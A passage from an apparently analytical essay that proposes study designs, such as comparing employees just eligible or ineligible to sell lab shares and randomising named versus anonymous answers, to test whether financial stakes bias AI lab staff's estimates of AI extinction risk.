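Researchers could also compare employees who just qualify to sell their shares with those who just miss out. Under the two-year rule in OpenAI's December 2024 sale, someone who had held stock for 25 months could sell millions of dollars' worth, while a colleague who had held it for 23 months had to wait. The two probably had similar beliefs beforehand. If money was holding down their estimates of the danger, the first should have become somewhat more worried after selling. One sale would include too few people near the cut-off, but researchers could combine several. Many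 Anthropic employees will be free to sell for the first time in spring 2027, so researchers who want to record their views beforehand would have to start soon.

Researchers could measure strategic speech by telling a randomly chosen half of the participants that their answers would appear under their names and promising the rest anonymity. If lab employees gave lower estimates when named and nonprofit staff gave higher ones, both groups would be adjusting their answers to suit their audience. The named half would have to agree in advance, and the most cautious employees would probably refuse, so the study might underestimate the effect.

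Prizes for accuracy are harder to arrange for forecasts of extinction, because no one would survive to collect them. Researchers could instead reward accurate forecasts of related events that resolve within a year, such as the number of serious incidents the labs will disclose. The results would show whether people who own shares in the labs underestimate these measurable dangers, but not whether they underestimate the risk of extinction.

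The Forecasting Research Institute already has some of what such a study needs. It knows where its panellists work, plans to survey them for at least three years, and has begun to repeat old questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how the institute asked again in 2026 about AI's impact on society by 2040, a question it first put to the panel in the summer of 2025. It could easily add questions about shareholdings. Getting enough lab employees to answer them would be much harder, because a person's employer, shares and start date could identify them even without a name. An independent body would have to hold the records, and the labs would have to promise not to ask for them.
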